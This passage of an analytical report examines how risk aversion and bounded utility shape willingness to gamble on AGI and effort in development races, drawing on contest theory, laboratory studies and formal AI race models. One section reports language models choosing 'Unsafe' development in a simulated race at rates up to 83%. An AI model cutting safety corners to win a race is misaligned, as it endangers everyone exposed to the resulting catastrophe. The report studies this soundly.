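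They also imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that earlier generations invented its happy past. If the true past was terrible, the world as a whole is still well below the ceiling, so small benefits matter more. A policy that helps a few people only if the history is false may then be better than one that helps everyone if the history is accurate, even though it almost certainly is accurate. A ceiling can therefore make an unlikely possibility more important than a large and nearly certain improvement, although the ceiling was introduced largely to avoid such choices.

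Unbounded utility also has strange consequences. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research on running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Someone who maximizes expected value with no upper bound on value should fund the research, even if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

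Wilkinson thinks we should accept conclusions of this kind because the alternatives are worse. He also thinks intuition is a poor guide to very small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He is right that people handle small probabilities badly, but this also weakens the intuition that a 0.1% increase in risk is negligible, which the devil's exchanges rely on.

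Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can reject such gambles in full generality without giving up at least one of three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. He adds that a positive case for even a weak version of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness also conflicts with the simple rule that a gamble can't be better than every one of its possible results. A reckless person can face a gamble where, whatever they win, they would give it up for a new ticket to the same gamble, even though they know they would want to exchange the next result too.

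These problems offer only limited guidance about AGI, where the disputed risks range from about 1% to 50%. The worst consequences of unbounded utility involve probabilities many billions of times smaller, so someone can reject recklessness and still accept a large risk for a realistic prize. A ceiling on utility can cause problems at ordinary probabilities, as in the coin toss. Tiny probabilities could still matter to a contestant far behind in the race. If the contestant's utility has no ceiling, a one-in-a-million chance of shaping the whole future may seem to justify almost any expense or danger.

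### Moral aims that grow with resources

Total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the clearest example of a moral view that sets no upper bound on value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that giving extra weight to equality or to the worst-off does not by itself create a bound. A utilitarian who thinks value is proportional to resources would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a chance at a thousand times today's resources, if the alternative were to keep today's resources forever.

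However, the alternative to building AGI this year is usually to keep the option of building it later and reaching the same galaxies, which extinction would remove. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compares delay with extinction risk from a utilitarian standpoint. It conservatively estimates that each second of delay in colonizing the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 100 trillion potential human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit the entire future, Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

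If humanity could use these resources for a billion years, and each year is equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the total. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than that. The utility function is the same straight line that gave a cutoff of 99.9%, except that waiting no longer means giving up the prize.

The delay would have to reduce the risk from AGI by much more if waiting were dangerous. If threats other than AI have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and AGI would end those threats, waiting ten years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, so the delay must reduce the risk from AGI by at least that much. A utilitarian should still wait ten years to reduce the risk from 10% to 8%. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive might refuse, because many of them would die in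 the meantime.

A rival could also change the answer by using the resources badly. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that survival is only part of what makes the future valuable. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilization would probably achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

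Figures like these could lead a contestant with linear aims to gamble. Suppose they expect their own victory to bring the best feasible future and a rival's victory to bring one a tenth as good. They should then accept up to a 90% risk of extinction to win, if losing carried no such risk. MacAskill himself, however, writes that we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still reach a near-best outcome.

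Doubt about one's own vision makes a gamble less attractive only if a mistake would do harm. Suppose the contestant has a one in ten chance of being right about the best future. If a mistaken vision would still produce a future as good as the rival's, the contestant should accept a risk of up to 47%. They should accept no risk if a mistaken vision would leave nothing of value, because victory would then be worth no more on average than defeat.

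A person can also think moral value is unlimited and still be unwilling to gamble for it. Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, distinguishes the value of an outcome from the utility that guides choices under risk. Someone might think that ten galaxies full of happy lives are ten times as good as one, yet prefer one for certain to a 10% chance of ten. Their utility is then a concave function of moral value. If the function also has a ceiling, it has all the problems of timidity described above.

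If moral value itself has a ceiling, we still have to decide what counts towards it. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people here could depend on how many good lives exist in distant galaxies. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse conclude that even if the value of the whole universe is bounded, it may still rise almost in a straight line over the part humanity can affect, because that part is so small.

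Suppose value is −1/(B + x), where x is humanity's resources (1 today) and B is the amount of equally good resources in use elsewhere. This function has a ceiling at zero. If declining the gamble means keeping today's resources forever, the cutoff for a thousandfold prize is about 50% when B is 1 and 98.9% when B is 100. When B is a million, it is 99.9%, the same as for a person with no ceiling. The result depends on the shape of the curve. With an exponential function, B would not affect the cutoff. With a curve like −1/(B + x), a ceiling makes a person cautious only if humanity's own future accounts for much of the distance to it.

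## Do risk-averse contestants exert less effort?

A person whose utility levels off quickly should accept little risk for a huge prize when they have no rivals, and we might expect the same person to spend less in a race for it. Contest theory mostly supports this, but the answer also depends on who pays for the effort and how the contest picks a winner. The standard models leave out catastrophe, so the loser misses out on the prize and loses what they spent, but nothing more.

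### The lottery contest

The simplest model is the Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. It works like a raffle in which people can buy as many tickets as they like. Two contestants compete for a prize R. If one spends x and the other y, the first wins with probability x / (x + y), so a contestant who does 60% of the spending has a 60% chance of winning. Neither gets back what they spent.

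*Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests* (Sahm, 2017) describes two opposite effects of risk aversion, which Skaperdas and Gan had discussed in 1995. The gambling effect makes a risk-averse contestant want fewer tickets, because tickets have a certain cost and an uncertain return. The self-protection effect makes the contestant want more tickets, because they reduce the chance of losing. *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games* (Konrad and Schlesinger, 1997) shows that either effect can be larger, so risk aversion alone does not determine whether effort rises or falls.

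Konrad and Schlesinger also consider spending that makes the prize bigger instead of easier to win. Risk aversion always reduces this kind of spending, because the spending leaves the winner richer and the loser poorer and so makes the contest riskier. An AI company spends money both to finish first and to make the finished system more valuable. In theory, risk aversion reduces the second kind of spending, but its effect on the first is unclear.

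### Why prudence lowers effort

The net effect in a contest between two identical people depends on whether they are prudent. A prudent person's marginal utility falls more and more slowly as wealth rises, so the third derivative of their utility function is positive. Anyone with CRRA utility and γ above zero is prudent.

To see why this matters, suppose a contestant starts with wealth w. Losing leaves L = w − x, and winning leaves W = w − x + R. Expected utility is

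[x / (x + y)] × u(W) + [y / (x + y)] × u(L).

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by y / (x + y)², which raises expected utility by that amount times u(W) − u(L). It also lowers wealth whether the contestant wins or loses, which reduces expected utility by the average of u′(W) and u′(L), weighted by the probabilities of winning and losing. The contestant adds effort until the gain and the loss are equal.

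Two identical contestants spend the same amount and win half the time each. The extra chance from one more unit is then 1 / (4x), and the condition becomes

[u(W) − u(L)] / (4x) = [u′(W) + u′(L)] / 2.

Solving for x gives

x = R/4 × A/M,

where A = [u(W) − u(L)] / R is the average marginal utility between losing and winning, and M = [u′(W) + u′(L)] / 2 is the mean of the marginal utilities at the two ends.

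For a risk-neutral person, marginal utility is the same at every level of wealth, so A equals M and each contestant spends a quarter of the prize. For a prudent person, the curve of marginal utility against wealth drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so a straight line between its ends lies above it. M is the average height of the line and A is the average height of the curve, so A is smaller than M and each contestant spends less than a quarter of the prize.

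Millner and Pratt showed in *Risk aversion and rent-seeking* (1991) that, with two contestants, risk-averse people spend less than risk-neutral ones if they are prudent, meaning that their marginal utility falls more and more slowly as they get richer. Nicolas Treich extended this result in 2010 to any number of identical contestants and to more general rules for picking the winner. With two contestants, prudence is also necessary. Risk-averse people spend exactly as much as risk-neutral ones if marginal utility falls along a straight line, and more if it falls faster and faster.

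Sahm gives an example in which a risk-averse contestant, whose utility is −(1 − z)² for wealth z below 1, faces a risk-neutral rival, and both spend a quarter of the prize. The risk-averse contestant cares only about the average and variance of their wealth. The variance is p(1 − p)R², where p is the chance of winning and R is the prize. At p = 1/2, a small change in p barely affects the variance, so the contestant can't do much to reduce the risk by spending a little more or less.

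A prudent contestant has another reason to exert less effort. Prudent people find a given gamble easier to bear when they are richer, and effort makes them poorer whether they win or lose. Sahm cites experiments in which risk-averse people also tend to be prudent, so the combination of traits that lowers effort is probably the most common one.

The comparisons so far are between risk-averse and risk-neutral contestants. Comparing a risk-averse pair with a more risk-averse pair requires a further condition. Sahm shows that the more risk-averse pair exerts less effort if its utility function can be obtained by applying an increasing, concave function with a positive third derivative (a prudent transformation) to the other pair's. Going from logarithmic utility to γ = 2 meets this condition, since −1/c = −exp(−ln c).

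### What a huge prize does to effort

The reduction depends on the size of the prize relative to the contestant's wealth. The figures below come from solving the symmetric condition for two contestants who each start with 100.

| Utility function | Effort for a prize of 100 | For 10,000 | For 1,000,000 | As the prize grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 | no limit |
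| logarithmic | 22.4 | 75 | 84.7 | approaches 100 |
| γ = 2 | 18.7 | 33.2 | 33.3 | approaches 33.3 |
| γ = 3 | 15.3 | 20 | 20 | approaches 20 |

For a prize of 100, the four kinds of contestant behave fairly similarly. For a prize of 10,000, a person with linear utility would like to spend 2,500, and would stake their whole 100 if they couldn't borrow the rest. A person with logarithmic utility spends about 75, which leaves them with 25 if they lose and 10,025 if they win. Their average marginal utility between those two wealth levels is ln(10,025/25) / 10,000, or 0.0006, while the mean of their marginal utilities at the two levels is 0.02. The ratio is 3%, so they spend only 3% of the 2,500 that a risk-neutral person would like to spend.

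With γ = 2, multiplying the prize by a hundred again changes almost nothing. In general, for γ above 1, effort approaches

w / (2γ − 1)

as the prize grows without limit. When the prize is enormous, the winner's utility is practically at its ceiling and the winner's marginal utility is practically zero. The condition for the best effort then reduces to x = L / [2(γ − 1)], and since L = w − x, this gives the formula. At γ = 1.5 a contestant never spends more than half of their wealth, and at γ = 3 never more than a fifth.

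With logarithmic utility, effort has no such limit short of the contestant's whole wealth, because a bigger prize always makes winning worth more. But effort rises toward that level very slowly. Raising the prize from 10,000 to a million increases effort by only about ten units.

Bounded utility caps effort because it caps the benefit of winning. But part of the restraint in the table arises because CRRA functions with γ of 1 or more make ending up with nothing infinitely bad, so nobody with such a function would ever spend everything. The function 1 − exp(−αz), where z is wealth and α is a constant, separates the two causes because it has a ceiling but gives a finite value to having nothing. Effort is still capped under this function. The symmetric effort is tanh(αR/2) / (2α), which can never exceed 1 / (2α), or 50 when α = 0.01. Wealth doesn't enter the formula.

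Jones's constant ū does not affect these results because nobody dies in an ordinary contest. Someone whose risk cutoff is very low because they value their life highly could therefore put as much effort into an ordinary contest as someone who values life less.

How much risk aversion reduces effort depends heavily on wealth. If each contestant starts with 10,000 instead of 100, effort for a prize of 10,000 is about 2,240 with logarithmic utility and 1,870 with γ = 2, only 11% and 25% below the risk-neutral amount of 2,500. If each starts with a million, effort is within one unit of 2,500 under either utility function. Even strongly curved utility has little effect on people who are rich compared with the prize. Few people or companies are rich compared with a prize that multiplies the world economy a thousandfold, so curvature should matter in a race for AGI if the contestants are spending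 their own money.

Uncertainty about the size of the prize should lower effort further. Treich also found that prudent, risk-averse contestants spend less on an uncertain prize than on a certain one with the same average value, according to *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017). Nobody knows what AGI would be worth to its owner, so this effect may be substantial.

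### When the contestants differ

If both sides have the same utility function, risk aversion reduces what they spend but leaves each with a 50% chance of winning. If one side is more risk-averse, it may be less likely to win. Skaperdas and Gan proved this for contestants with constant absolute risk aversion, as in the utility function 1 − exp(−αz). If two such contestants differ only in their risk aversion, the less risk-averse one spends more and is more likely to win. Sahm extends the result to other utility functions, provided that the more risk-averse contestant is also sufficiently prudent compared with the other. His proof does not cover every case, and he leaves open exactly when the result holds.

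The gap in effort can be very large when the prize is very large. Suppose a contestant with logarithmic utility competes with one with γ = 2 for a prize of 10,000, and each has wealth of 100. The first spends about 86 and the second only about 7, so the first wins 93% of the time. The γ = 2 contestant would have spent 33 against someone with the same utility function. The rival's higher spending makes their own spending less effective, so they have little reason to spend more. Even if they spent half of their remaining wealth, they would still have less than an even chance of winning.

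Risk tolerance can also make up for a lack of skill. In *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, March and Sahm analyse contests in which one side is more able and the other less risk-averse. If the difference in risk aversion is large enough compared with the difference in ability, the less able side becomes the favourite once the prize is big enough. In the previous example, if each unit spent by the γ = 2 contestant counts double, that contestant spends about 30 and the logarithmic contestant about 77, and the logarithmic contestant still wins 56% of the time.

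Greater risk aversion lowers a contestant's chance of winning as a rule, but March and Sahm find one exception: it can raise the chance for a contestant who already has a big advantage. This contestant expects to win and has more to protect, so the self-protection effect can outweigh the gambling effect.

In *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, Cornes and Hartley (2008) cite their earlier finding about contestants with constant but different levels of absolute risk aversion. As the number of contestants grows, the more risk-averse ones stop spending altogether, and total effort approaches what it would be if everyone were like the least risk-averse contestant. This fits Growiec and Prettner's suspicion that the people who decide about AGI have an unusual appetite for risk, because more cautious people may have dropped out before the decision arises.

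Cornes and Hartley also find that when contestants are unequal but all prudent, and none has more than a 50% chance of winning, total effort is lower than it would be if they were risk-neutral. This result doesn't cover races with a clear favourite, which include every two-sided contest between unequal rivals.

Even identical contestants can behave very differently. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, ten people with the utility function c − 0.45c² compete for a prize of 1. In one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that nobody wants to change alone, each person spends about 0.056. In others, any three of them spend 0.184 each and the other seven spend nothing. Total spending is almost the same, 0.56 or 0.55, but the number of active competitors drops from ten to three. With this utility function, absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, which is unusual. Sahm cites a proof that there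 is only one equilibrium if absolute risk aversion stays constant or falls with wealth, as it does for every CRRA function.

### When only the winner pays

All of these results assume that losers pay for their effort. Liu and colleagues study contests in which only the winner pays, and find that risk aversion increases effort in them, whether or not contestants are prudent. Effort also rises with the degree of risk aversion.

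Professional golf is one example. An investor may pay all of a new player's expenses in return for a share of any winnings, so a player who loses owes nothing. Extra effort therefore raises the chance of winning without making a loss any worse, and its cost comes out of the prize. This removes the part of the gambling effect that comes from the loser's lost stake, but the self-protection effect remains.

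The reversal can be strong in a version where each side promises to pay an amount x if it wins. Liu and colleagues compare this to firms that bid for a local government's construction project by promising amenities. If each side has wealth of 100 and the prize is 10,000, Liu and colleagues' condition for the best effort gives the following amounts.

| Utility function | Effort when both sides pay | Effort when only the winner pays |
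|---|---|---|
| linear | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| logarithmic | 75 | 6,485 |
| γ = 2 | 33 | 8,728 |

The person with γ = 2 would give up 87% of the prize to improve their chance of getting the rest. With the remaining 1,272 they would still be almost fourteen times richer than before, and another few thousand would add little to their utility. Diminishing utility therefore makes contestants willing to give up most of the prize when only the winner pays, even though it makes a bigger prize hardly worth more effort when both sides pay.

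The leaders of AI companies are somewhere between these two columns. A founder who tries to build AGI with shareholders' money resembles the sponsored golfer, since the shareholders bear most of the financial loss if a rival wins. The founder still loses years of work and perhaps a reputation. But outside funding makes personal risk aversion less likely to reduce effort, and risk aversion could even lead the founder to spend more.

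Investors limit spending because, as Liu and colleagues note, they won't fund a contestant unless they expect to get back at least what the contestant spends. In a symmetric contest where investors sponsor the contestants in return for a share of the winnings, total spending therefore cannot exceed the prize. That limit still allows very high spending if investors expect the prize to be enormous.

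### When the best effort wins, and when everyone gets a share

An all-pay auction may be a better model than a lottery contest for a race in which a slightly faster rival takes everything. Everyone pays in both, but the highest bidder in an all-pay auction is certain to win, whereas a lottery contest gives the smaller spender some chance.

Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006), in *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players*, assume that each player knows how much the prize is worth to them but not how much it is worth to others. Risk aversion makes players who place a low value on the prize bid less, because they will probably lose and don't want to waste money. It makes players who place a high value on the prize bid more, because they will probably win and don't want to risk losing it.

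In their example with two players, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and utility is x − εx², where ε is a small number that measures risk aversion. Their approximate formula for the best bid at value v is

v²/2 + ε(v⁴/2 − v³/3).

The second term is negative for values below two-thirds and positive above. With ε = 0.25, a player with the highest possible value bids 0.54 instead of 0.50. Total bidding rises slightly in this case, but it falls if most players have values close to the maximum. So risk aversion can raise or lower total effort in an all-pay auction, and it raises the effort of the players who value the prize most.

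*Heterogeneous risk/loss aversion in complete information all-pay auctions* finds that when players know each other's values, the more risk-averse players can bid higher than the others and win more often. The rule that cautious contestants spend less and lose therefore depends on luck in the lottery contest.

Competitors may also divide the prize, as companies do when they compete for shares of a market. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2016) assumes that each contestant's share of the prize equals its share of total effort, and that the prize's total value is uncertain. Greater risk aversion then always lowers effort, even without prudence, because more effort gives a contestant a larger share of a risky asset.

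If the value of the prize is certain, however, their formula gives an effort of a quarter of the prize for any utility function. Two people with wealth of 100 and γ = 2 would each spend 2,500 to divide a prize of 10,000 in proportion to effort, if they could borrow against their sure share, compared with 33 if the winner took all. They would spend more because sharing removes the risk of losing everything. To restrain effort, an agreement of the kind Drexler proposes would have to fix the shares in advance, or at least not make them depend on who spent the most.

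### Contests in the laboratory

Most experiments find that risk-averse people put less effort into contests. March and Sahm cite Millner and Pratt's 1991 experiment and later ones by Anderson and Freeborn in 2010 and Sheremeta in 2011, all of which found a significant reduction. According to Cornes and Hartley, the 1991 results were consistent with the prediction about prudence. Millner and Pratt's earlier experiment, from 1989, is harder to interpret because, as Potters (1998) points out, it let subjects decide one after another within a time limit, whereas the theory assumes that they decide at the same moment.

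March and Sahm ran a more detailed test in which subjects repeatedly played two-person lottery contests, first for a low prize and at the end for one five times as large. In one version, one subject's effort counted twice as much as the other's. Before choosing their effort, both learned roughly how risk-averse their opponent was.

As predicted, a subject did better against a more risk-averse opponent. Greater risk aversion lowered a subject's own chance of winning, except where that chance was already high. But a less risk-averse subject with less effective effort never became the favourite, and the larger prize raised such a subject's chances only by a small and statistically insignificant amount. March and Sahm suggest that an even higher prize might have made them the favourite. That is possible, but the theory may also exaggerate the effect. Their simulations show that risk aversion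 matters much less with CRRA functions than with the constant absolute risk aversion they use for their main predictions.

People in these experiments also tend to spend far more than any standard model predicts. Prudent, risk-averse subjects should spend less than a quarter of the prize, which is the prediction for risk-neutral players, yet March and Sahm describe a large literature in which average effort is well above a quarter. *Loss aversion and rent-seeking* reports that subjects spent less if they had more loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Theory predicts this, but subjects at every level of loss aversion still spent more than predicted, and the effect of loss aversion weakened as they repeated the contest.

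Schmidt, Shupp and Walker compared individual choices in three contests that should lead to identical behaviour if everyone is risk-neutral. The choices did not fit the standard equilibrium under any mixture of risk preferences. The researchers could reproduce similar patterns by combining different risk preferences with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they cost more. Measured risk aversion can therefore help predict who will spend less than others, but it poorly predicts how much anyone will spend.

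Another reason for caution in applying these results to AGI is that laboratory prizes are tiny compared with the subjects' total wealth. At such stakes, a person with ordinary CRRA utility should behave almost exactly like a risk-neutral one, as in the case of contestants who each own a million. The differences found in experiments must therefore reflect something other than the slowly declining value of each extra dollar, perhaps a dislike of losing or a habit of treating each gamble separately. We can't tell from these experiments how someone would compete for a prize large enough to bring their utility close to its ceiling.

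### People in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested risk preferences in a game that looks more like AI development. The study analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company in front then won 100 units, and companies that tied split the prize.

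Choosing Unsafe was faster, but it exposed the winner to a possible setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. A player's unsafe choices could never cause a setback for the rival, and a player who finished behind faced no setback at all, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one side's haste endangers everyone.

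Before the race, each participant chose among gambles in a standard test of risk preference. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, that these choices would help explain unsafe play and that a higher maximum risk would reduce it. But risk preferences had no significant effect on unsafe play, and the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% behaved almost identically.

The payoffs may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the rival always plays Safe. A contestant who does the same ties and gets 59 units. Playing Unsafe once wins the race. Even with the 90% maximum risk, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, and the average payoff is about 99 units. Only someone very risk-averse about small sums would refuse that gamble, so moderate differences in risk preference might have little effect on choices.

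The participants responded more clearly to their rivals. When a pair was level and a participant had played Safe in the last round, the odds that the participant would now play Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe in that round. Participants who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to play it more often later.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe choice if both players had just played Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was in the opposite direction for participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations do not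 show that one round's choice caused the next. The response to a rival's unsafe play is more believable, since it was significant in both versions.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player game. The models varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
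|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Individual people used a much wider range of strategies than most of the models. People and models with similar averages could also act for different reasons. In a statistical analysis of the human data, the rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum setback risk.

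These figures are poor evidence of the models' attitudes to risk. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When they gave it the correct payoffs for each round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. They tested only this model, and stronger models may do better, but a player that cannot calculate its expected payoff isn't weighing a prize against a risk in the way that contest theory assumes.

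Instructions about risk had a large effect on some models. In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano descriptions of its company's executive, based on the same kind of gamble scale that the human participants had faced. When it was in the lead, the model played Unsafe 6% of the time with the two lowest levels of the scale and 63% with the two highest. Among people, measured risk preference had not predicted unsafe play. But a test measured the people's preferences, while the prompt assigned the model's, and the model may simply have acted out the character it was given.

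## Does caution survive when rivals race and everyone bears the risk?

In a race to build AGI, one side's haste may kill both sides. This gives a cautious contestant a reason to hold back that they would not have in an ordinary contest, but holding back does not protect them from a rival who hurries.

### A race in which effort creates the danger

A small model, which is this report's own, combines the two effects. Two equal contestants choose efforts x and y, and the first wins with probability x / (x + y), as in the lottery contest. Their total effort, T = x + y, also creates the danger. In suitable units, T is the probability of a catastrophe that kills both. Catastrophe has utility zero, and effort has no other cost. The first contestant's expected utility is

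(1 − T) × {u(lose) + (x/T) × [u(win) − u(lose)]}.

One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by y/T², which is worth something only if both survive. It also lowers the chance of survival by one unit, which costs the contestant the utility they could expect from surviving. When x and y are equal, the benefit is (1 − T) × [u(win) − u(lose)] / (2T), and the cost is the average of u(win) and u(lose). Neither side wants to change its effort when the two are equal, which happens at

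T = ½ × [1 − u(lose)/u(win)].

The expression in brackets, called the stake here, is the fraction of the winner's utility that the loser misses out on. The equilibrium risk is half the stake. The table applies the three utility functions from the start of the report to a winner who will consume a thousand times as much as today.

| The loser's life | u = 5 + c (linear) | u = 6 + ln c (logarithmic) | u = 7 − 1/c (γ = 2) |
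|---|---|---|---|
| Half the winner's prize | 25% | 2.7% | 0.007% |
| Today's consumption | 50% | 27% | 7% |
| A fifth of today's consumption | 50% | 33% | 36% |
| As bad as catastrophe | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first two rows, a more curved utility function makes the race much safer. If the loser keeps today's life, the stake equals the highest risk a lone contestant would accept, so the race settles at half that risk. In the third row, contestants with γ = 2 create more danger than those with logarithmic utility. In the last row, the utility function makes no difference.

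The contestants as a pair gain nothing from this risk. Each still wins half the time, as they would if both had made a tiny effort and created almost no danger. Safer methods don't reduce the risk either, because if research halved the danger from each unit of effort, both sides would exert twice as much. That exact offset is unrealistic because real effort takes money and talent, but competitors can still respond to safer methods by going faster.

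More competitors make the race more dangerous. With n equal contestants, the risk is (n − 1)/n times the stake. Five contestants with γ = 2 would create an 11% risk if losers kept today's standard of living and a 57% risk if losers fell to a fifth of it.

One cautious contestant can restrain a bold one. If their stakes are a and b, the risk is ab/(a + b), and the contestant with stake a wins with probability a/(a + b). Suppose a cautious contestant with γ = 2 faces a bold one with linear utility, and the loser keeps today's life. The cautious contestant wins only one race in eight, but the risk is 12.5%, a quarter of what two contestants with linear utility would create, because the bold one needs little effort to stay ahead.

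### Why fear of losing defeats caution

With a more curved utility function, winning adds less utility and losing takes more away. Multiplying today's consumption by a thousand adds 6.9 units of utility under the logarithmic function but only one unit with γ = 2. Falling to a fifth of today's consumption reduces utility by 1.6 units under the first function and by four under the second.

The prize is therefore almost irrelevant to the most cautious contestants. If the winner only keeps today's standard of living and the loser falls to a fifth of it, the risk is 7% with linear utility, 13% with logarithmic utility and 33% with γ = 2. Adding the thousandfold prize raises the γ = 2 figure by only two percentage points. Fear of losing accounts for nearly all of these contestants' effort, though an observer might infer from their racing that they badly wanted the prize.

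With γ = 2, the contestants would also regret the race if the loser falls to a fifth of today's consumption, because the expected utility of racing is then only 2.9, compared with 6 for today's life. If the loser keeps today's life, the expected utility of racing is slightly above 6, so the contestants gain a little despite the danger.

The 36% in the table is probably too high, because the function with γ = 2 undervalues life on a low income. If we use γ = 2 above today's consumption and the logarithmic function below it, the figure drops to 19%, which is still more than twice the 7% that applies when the loser keeps today's life.

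How much a country would lose by finishing second depends partly on whether AGI gives the winner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological superiority for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing usually expect this. They question whether the first country to build AGI would get such an advantage, and note that without it the losers could catch up and would have much less to fear. Katzke and Futerman add that a race could undermine liberal democracy, which would make even victory worth less to many citizens.

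In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) uses history to estimate roughly how the loser of an AI race might fare. Japan lost the Second World War, but by 1980 its output per person was about 77% of America's. One generous peace is weak evidence of how a far more powerful winner would treat the loser, and income does not measure lost freedom. A country that expected to become rich but powerless might still regard defeat as a disaster.

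Currie also puts Jones's utility function into a race where the loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. The contestants eventually stop because growth makes both sides rich enough that survival matters more than winning, but they often stop too late. In Currie's main example, which uses logarithmic utility, the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption and the leader starts with an advantage worth 1.8 years of AI use. The draft's formula gives a race of 139 years and a 75% risk, but it omits the extra growth a challenger would gain by overtaking. Including that growth gives about 239 years and a 91% risk, against 40 years and 33% for Jones's planner. With γ = 2, the race lasts about 16 years at a 15% risk, compared with 4.5 years and 4% for the planner. The greater curvature shortens the race and lowers the risk because the loser shares in the growth.

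### Enmity

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes the stake under the name "enmity". Enmity, written e, equals 1 − u(lose)/u(win). The model assumes nothing about how utility depends on wealth, so e can be calculated from any utility function. This is the model that Bova and colleagues extended with a windfall clause.

Two teams with no ill will toward each other can still have high enmity, e, in this sense if each expects the loser to be poor or powerless. Building trust reduces e only if it changes how the winner would treat the loser, what the loser expects, or how much each side minds the other's success.

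Teams again give up speed for safety, but now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium all n teams choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, the range of possible capabilities. Winning is worth e more than losing if the AI is safe, which has probability s, so the team gains se/μ per unit of safety cut. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 1/n per unit. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

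The next table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for teams that know each other's capabilities, to two teams with μ = 1.

| Utility and the loser's consumption | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, today's | 0.54 | 7% | 44% |
| γ = 2, today's | 0.14 | 0% | 14% |
| Logarithmic, a fifth of today's | 0.66 | 24% | 51% |
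| γ = 2, a fifth of today's | 0.71 | 30% | 54% |

The pattern matches the small model. With γ = 2, the race is much safer if the loser keeps the life it has today and slightly more dangerous if the loser ends up much worse off. This agreement is reassuring because the models describe danger differently, one as a product of both sides' effort and the other as the winner's neglect of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. A team that does not know where it stands must weigh small changes in its chance of winning against the danger to itself. When capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is and gives up as much safety as it needs to stay ahead. The risk falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then helps a team little compared with differences in skill.

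The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. In the small model, such teams would push the risk above 50%. With γ = 2, enmity exceeds 1 if the loser's consumption falls below a seventh of today's average, although the utility function is least believable at such low consumption.

### When both sides can pause

Contestants in these models choose how hard to race, but governments may also be able to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state wins, or pause to develop superintelligence without that risk. Pausing slows a state down, but one side may still eventually win.

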